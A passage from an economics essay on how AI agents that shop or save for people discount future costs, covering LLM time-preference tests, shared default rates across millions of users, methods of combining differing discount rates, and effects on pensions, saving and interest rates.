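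Models seem to make more coherent choices than they used to. The interest rate had no effect on GPT-3.5's choices, while the best models in the 2026 test almost always kept to a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues still found many small models that did not, so the improvement does not extend to every model a company might build an agent on.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and larger sums in 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices well, and the paper inferred that such models give the future a lot of weight. Such a curve flattens out over long delays, but the weight it gives the future also depends on its discount parameter, k. A sum due in five years keeps 62.5% of its value if k is 0.01 per month, but only about 3% if k is 0.5. Showing that GPT-4o values the future highly therefore requires its k, and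 even then, choices over delays of up to five years would reveal little about how it weighs a leak a hundred years away. A hyperbolic curve would also make an agent prone to time inconsistency.

Mazeika and colleagues' usual method can also hide the effects of the order in which options appear. They ask a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, accept only "A" or "B" as an answer, and combine the results from both orders. A model that always picks the first option then looks indifferent between the two.

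### Tests in which the model has to act

A questionnaire states every sum and date, but an agent often has to decide whether to act now or wait for something better. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated job search in which a model accepts or rejects a series of offers. Suppose a jobseeker with no income gets one offer a month, equally likely to pay $3,000 or $3,300 a month permanently. If she turns down $3,000, she loses a month's pay in return for an expected gain of $150 in every later month. This is worthwhile only if her discount rate is below 5% a month (150/3,000). Researchers can use the offers a model accepts to work out the discount factor that would explain its choices.

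Cook and colleagues found that a consistent set of preferences often explained the models' choices less well in the job search than in simple games about dividing money, and that these preferences were more fragile in the job search. The models' discount factors may be unstable. But a model that underestimates its chance of a better offer will also accept too early, and so look impatient even if it gives later pay full weight.

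*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to separate these explanations. It has language models play three games in which players can gain at the expense of a group or a shared resource. It then estimates how much each model discounts later rounds and, separately, how often the model looks only one move ahead. An agent that takes too many fish from a shared lake may give little weight to next year, or it may not have worked out that the stock will shrink. Telling it to be more patient would help only in the first case.

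Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 standard tests of how much they value their own gains, other people's gains, equality and the environment. The scores did not consistently predict the models' behaviour in the games, although behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in the others. The tests did not measure patience, so these findings are only indirect evidence about discounting. They still give a principal a reason to be wary of an agent's questionnaire score, particularly since Cook and colleagues found time preferences fragile even within a single task.

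### What a principal can find out

A principal who wants to predict what her agent will buy would learn more from testing it on the kind of purchase she plans to delegate than from the published discount rates. Those rates vary with the method, the wording and the order of the options, and developers may replace a model soon after someone tests it.

For the refrigerator, she could keep the extra price at $300 and vary the yearly saving. If the agent switches to the efficient model once it saves about $35 a year, it is discounting at about 3%. If it switches only at about $72, its rate is about 20%. She should repeat each question, changing the order of the refrigerators and how they are described. If the switching point changes a lot, the agent has no stable rate for this purchase, and averaging the results would not give it one. Even a stable rate for refrigerators would not show how the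 agent will treat her pension.

If she already knows which rate she wants, she can give it to the agent, which then needs no default as long as it applies the rate correctly. The deadline test gives some reason to expect that it will, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an explicit deadline every time, although without one its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Following a discount rate is harder than following a deadline, so she should still check a few of the agent's purchases.

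## What one rate does across millions of decisions

A developer's default discount rate applies to the purchases of every user who doesn't change it, while a rate set by one user applies only to her own. Suppose a million workshop owners use agents from one developer, and each needs a degreasing machine. If every agent discounts its user's costs at 20% and ignores harm to neighbours, they all buy the cheaper machine. The users gain a total of about $371 million by their own valuation, and in 100 years the solvent does $5 billion of damage to other people's wells. As with a single machine, whether the damage outweighs the gain depends on the social discount rate.

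If the purchase was right for one user, it is still right for a million, because multiplying both sides of the comparison by a million does not change which is larger. Scale even helps in one way, because a developer could run a compensation fund that no single user would set up. But a million agents with the same setting behave differently from a million people who each choose for themselves.

### A million separate mistakes or one shared mistake

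For a user who counts only her own costs, the cheaper machine is the better choice if her discount rate is above about 8.1%. Suppose 60% of the million owners have rates above that. If they chose for themselves, they would buy 600,000 of the cheaper machines, which would cause $3 billion of damage. If every agent uses the same default rate, the agents buy either a million of the cheaper machines or none. A default of 20% gives the wrong machine to the 400,000 more patient users, and a default of 3% gives the wrong one to the other 600,000. Changing the default from 8% to 8.3% would switch every purchase, and a developer might make that change by accident when replacing the underlying model.

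One default also means that if one agent is wrong, the others probably are too. Suppose all one million owners would be better off with the efficient machine, and each has an independent 30% chance of buying the cheaper one by mistake. They will almost certainly buy between 298,000 and 302,000 of the cheaper machines. If there is instead a 30% chance that the developer has chosen the wrong default, the agents will buy either a million cheaper machines or none. The expected damage is $1.5 billion in both cases, but with the shared default the actual damage is either $5 billion or nothing. The shared mistake is worse if groundwater can absorb a little solvent but not a lot.

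People also make correlated errors, because they read the same advertisements and misleading labels. An error in a shared rate is also easier to correct, because the developer can change one setting instead of persuading a million people, but somebody has to notice it first. Users might notice their solvent bills within a year, while the damage to the wells could stay hidden for decades.

No single user has much reason to look for the mistake, since her own machine adds only a millionth of the damage. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes a similar problem among firms that delegate computing capacity to AI agents, where each investor takes a shared risk as given although together they determine it. Prices may not reveal the mistake either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that errors by agents that shop for people could stop prices from reflecting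 what people want. If a default rate leads agents to buy a million of the cheaper machines, manufacturers will see strong demand for them and may stop making the other kind.

The developer can avoid much of this for the users' own costs by letting each agent use a different rate. It cannot do the same for the wells if it wants one policy on harm to others, because the users will disagree about how much that harm counts.

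### Averaging 1% and 7%

Suppose half the users would discount the damage at 1% a year and the other half at 7%. The developer could average either the rates or the discount factors. The average rate is 4%, which gives the $5 billion of damage a present value of $99 million. That is less than the users' gain of $371 million, so the agents should buy the cheaper machines. The discount factor over 100 years is 0.370 at 1% and 0.001 at 7%, for an average of about 0.185. With that factor, the damage has a present value of $927 million, which is more than the gain, so the agents should not buy them.

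An average factor of 0.185 is equivalent to a single rate of about 1.7%, well below 4%. The equivalent rate falls as the delay grows, for the same reason it does when nobody knows the right rate.

| Delay in years | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 0.742 | 0.131 | 0.437 | 2.8% |
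| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.051 | below 0.001 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

The rate for waiting one more year, from year 100 to year 101, is only 1.02%. Weitzman (1998) proves in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that this yearly rate always approaches the lowest rate in the mixture. He argues for averaging discount factors rather than rates, because the factors measure what a later dollar is worth now.

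### Doubt and disagreement

Weitzman was writing about uncertainty, not disagreement between people. He thought nobody could know what capital will earn a century from now. A technology not yet imagined might make growth very fast, or the world might become crowded, polluted and disappointing. Each possibility implies a different rate, but only one will come true, and people have to invest before they find out which. His calculation also assumes that the investment is small and that its payoff doesn't depend on which future arrives.

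Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, reach a similar result without uncertainty. They consider people with different constant rates of pure time preference, ρ, who share an income efficiently. Suppose two people have a ρ of 1% and 7%, their total income never grows, and η is 1. They start with equal shares. The impatient person gives up later consumption for earlier consumption, so after 30 years the patient one receives about 85% of the income. The group's ρ is an average of the two, weighted in this case by consumption, and it falls from 4% at the start to about 1.9%. In a market, the impatient person would borrow from the patient one, and the group's rate would be the interest rate.

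The falling rate looks the same in both cases, but a developer should respond to them differently. If the developer is unsure what capital will earn, research and experience can narrow the range, and it can update its agents as it learns. If its users simply care about the future to different degrees, no research will show which half is right about the wells. *Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) compares calling someone's rate incorrect to calling a preference for whisky over wine incorrect. In this case, the developer has to decide whose preferences count and how much.

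Weitzman later blurred the distinction. *The Social Discount Rate as a Function of Individuals’ Time Preferences*, by Long, Zerbe and Davis, describes a 2001 paper in which he surveyed 2,160 economists, treated each as equally likely to know the correct rate, and averaged the present values their answers implied. The mean answer was about 4%. His recommended rates fell from 4% for the first five years to 3%, 2% and then 1% from year 76, and to about zero after 300 years. If the agents apply those rates one after another, the damage to the wells has a present value of roughly $660 million, so they should refuse the cheaper machines. But some of those economists probably disagreed about ethics rather than facts, and treating them as equally likely to be correct does not fit that kind of disagreement well.

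Long and his colleagues would also average citizens' discount factors with equal weights, but their reason is respect for consumer sovereignty. They warn that people might later regret policies chosen this way, and that the method requires the distribution of people's discount rates, which researchers have not been able to measure reliably.

### Constantine and Patience

A falling rate causes problems when the developer learns nothing new and the users still disagree. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates this with a household of two. Constantine multiplies wellbeing by 0.5 for each day of delay, and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. Both are consistent. Their agent must choose between giving each of them 10 units of wellbeing today and giving each of them 15 tomorrow, and it picks the option with the higher total discounted value.

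Suppose an agent can give Constantine and Patience 10 each today or 15 each tomorrow, and it picks the option with the higher total value to them. For each day of delay, Constantine multiplies a reward's value by 0.5 and Patience by 0.8. The earlier option is worth 10 + 10 = 20, and the later one 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5, so the agent takes the 10. If both options are a day further away, the earlier one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. When the day arrives, it faces the original choice and takes the 10 after all, even though Constantine has wanted the 10 and Patience the 15 all along.

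Jackson and Yariv prove that other ways of combining people's values have the same problem as adding them up. If people discount a shared stream of consumption at different constant rates, any time-consistent way of scoring plans that respects their unanimous preferences must copy one person and ignore the rest. Roughly, consistency in their sense requires a single constant discount factor, as Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960. Respecting unanimity while taking account of two people requires mixing their discount factors, and the mixture does not give a constant rate, as with Ana and Ben. Voting does not help either, because with enough plans to choose from, a majority can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

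The household's reversal looks exactly like present bias. If a large group's daily discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give a reward t days away is 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k equal to 1. An agent that learns from a couple's joint account could therefore infer a present bias that neither of them has, and start correcting it.

Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one person chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. About three quarters of these planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

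### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem depends on an assumption that Jackson and Yariv left implicit. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency requires a group not only to keep to its plans but also to satisfy time invariance, meaning that it ranks future plans the same way whatever the date. Someone who discounts at a constant rate satisfies both conditions, but a group whose members have different rates can satisfy only one unless it copies a single member.

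Millner and Heal show that a group can keep to its plans by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor each day. After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Taking the 10 at once is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and waiting is worth 15 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.35. These are the same values as when the agent made the plan, so it waits.

The drawback is that Constantine loses influence. After ten days he has less than 1% of the weight, so Patience becomes a dictator in practice, though not from the start. Millner and Heal defend the shift with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers, while Bertha has been careful. A time-invariant planner would divide what is left equally again, taking money from Bertha and giving it to Ada. Most people would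 find that unfair, so Millner and Heal think the original division should stand.

The story is less persuasive for Constantine. Ada has already enjoyed her share, but Constantine and Patience consume the same things, so he loses his say without having had more than Patience. The best reply is that his impatience counted fully when they made the plan and that he cared little then about the later days, though this may not satisfy him when those days arrive.

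Millner and Heal also question the laboratory evidence. Jackson and Yariv's planners never revisited their choices, so the experiments did not test whether the planners would keep to a plan. Millner and Heal cite a study of real households that found considerable support for a model whose weights shift in this way.

### Households, firms and public bodies

An agent acting for a couple can often avoid combining their rates. If they divide some of their money, as the twins did, the agent can apply each person's rate to that person's share. The couple still has to agree on the boiler and how fast to spend their pension. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to have about 50% more years left than he does, so even two people with the same ρ could sensibly want different plans.

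For these shared decisions, the agent could record the plan and change it only if both partners agree. Heal and Millner prove that once a group has adopted an efficient plan, no later change will benefit one member without hurting another. Requiring unanimous consent therefore protects the plan even if the group's preferences are inconsistent. But the proof assumes that the members learn nothing new. If the couple's roof collapses, the agent should ask them again, and one of them could then use a veto to get a better deal.

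An agent acting for a firm with publicly traded shares can compare investments at the market return for similar risks, without averaging the owners' patience. Shareholders who want money sooner can sell some of their shares, and those who want it later can reinvest their dividends. If the firm is a small partnership whose members cannot easily sell, the agent has to average their patience, as it does for the household.

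Britain publishes a schedule of discount rates that are lower for effects further in the future, and so does France, according to Freeman, Groom and Pizer. An agent that restarts such a schedule at each review may abandon a flood barrier it approved five years earlier, even though the costs and risks haven't changed.

The people a public body represents also change. Millner and Heal imagine a country that finds enough oil to last for generations and lets the citizens alive at each time decide how much to extract. They predict, without recommending it, that each generation will decide again using its own mixture of patient and impatient opinions, whatever its predecessors planned. An agent cannot prevent this by holding later citizens to an earlier vote, because those citizens never agreed to the plan.

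### Whether patient agents would raise total saving

AI agents that use a low discount rate by default might increase saving across the economy. Nobody seems to have measured this, but economists have studied simpler defaults in workplace pensions for decades. Under automatic enrolment, an employer puts new workers into a pension plan unless they opt out. Under automatic escalation, their contributions rise each year unless they object.

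NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* includes a graph of early results in which automatic enrolment leads to much higher participation. But in the same graph, participation among workers hired before the policy also climbed, from about 25% in the first month to about 80% by month 20.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured the long-run effect of automatic enrolment and automatic escalation on saving. They compared 62,430 employees hired by nine American firms in the year after the firms introduced automatic policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same savings, after subtracting withdrawals and any employer contributions that the employee lost by leaving early. Automatic enrolment on its own raised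 saving by 0.6% of income, and adding escalation to existing enrolment raised it by 0.2%. The average increase across all nine firms was also 0.6%. A simple extrapolation from the first year, in the style of earlier research, gave 2.6%. For someone who earns $50,000, the measured increase is $300 a year and the extrapolated increase is $1,300.

Choi and colleagues give four main reasons:

- Workers outside the automatic plans raised their own contributions over time, which closed much of the gap.
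- Many people opted out of escalation. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third.
- Many workers changed jobs before they had a right to all of their employer's contributions.
- On leaving, people withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

The nine firms may not be typical, and more people accept escalation in data from Vanguard, a large pension provider. When Choi and colleagues adjusted for this, the combined effect of enrolment and escalation rose to 1.1% of income. They also assumed that workers who left would behave the same way at their next employer.

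We can only guess how much of this applies to AI agents. An agent would stay with its user when she changed jobs, so it could stop some of the leaks by carrying over her contribution rate and moving her old pension instead of cashing it in. Choi and colleagues recommend building tools to carry high contribution rates from one job to the next. But they also cite a model in which present bias makes people both accept a savings default and spend the money once they can reach it. A present-biased user could tell her agent to release her savings, switch to an agent that would, or borrow on a card that her agent does not see.

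The closest recent evidence about AI comes from *S$^2$-MAS* (2026), a simulation in which one model with 9 billion parameters decided how Chinese households divided their income between spending and cash. Given the same finances, the model spent 25.8% on average, while a benchmark that calculated the rational choice spent 38.4%. Over four months the model spent 30% less than the benchmark, and it ended the year with 13,094 yuan more in cash per household. When it received advice from the benchmark, its spending rose to slightly above the benchmark's. The model was standing in for simulated households, not managing real people's money, but the result still shows how one shared model can shift a whole population's savings in the same direction, and how changing its instructions can reverse the shift.

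### From saving to interest rates

More patience should lower interest rates. When people are more patient they save more, so lenders have more money to offer and borrowers can pay less for it. Firms then borrow more to build capital, and each addition to capital usually earns less than the one before. This follows from standard economic models, but the size of the effect AI agents would have is conjecture.

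Heal and Millner derive the long-run limit in a model where people share a stock of capital. The return on capital eventually falls to the ρ of the most patient person, who ends up with all the consumption because the others have traded theirs away. Their example is an economy without technological progress. If everyone there had a ρ of 4%, the return on capital would settle at 4%. If agents made everyone save as if ρ were 2%, the return would settle at 2%, and the economy would have about 25% more capital and 7% more output.

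Reaching that limit could take generations. Gollier and Zeckhauser's weighted average gives a better idea of the initial effect. If agents lowered the rate that guides a tenth of the economy's consumption by 5 percentage points, the group's rate would fall by about half a point. The evidence on pensions suggests a far smaller change. If 100 million users earning $50,000 each saved another 0.6% of their income, they would raise the world's annual saving by $30 billion, or about 0.1%.

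Other effects of AI could easily outweigh this. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to replace human labour and believe that richer households will control more of it. They save about 80% of their income at first, because each wants a larger share than the others. Interest rates also rise, to between 10% and 16% depending on how soon people expect such AI. Without this competition, households save less than usual. The paper calls these numbers illustrative and suggests that a more realistic model would produce more plausible saving. But if households save to compete for future wealth, they can save more without interest rates falling.

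An agent that takes its discount rate from the market uses a rate that agents could help to set. This does not matter much when the agent buys a refrigerator, because its user can save or borrow at that rate whatever caused it.

It matters more if agents use the market rate to decide how much people should save. In an economy without growth, the stock of capital stops changing when its return equals people's ρ. If agents set ρ equal to whatever capital currently earns, the two are always equal, and any level of saving looks correct. Nordhaus used the interest rate partly because it reflects how patient people are, and it would no longer do so.

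Agents that discount the damage to the wells at a market rate of 4% buy the cheaper machines. If extra saving lowered that rate to 2%, they would refuse those machines, even though nobody's view of what they owe the neighbours had changed.
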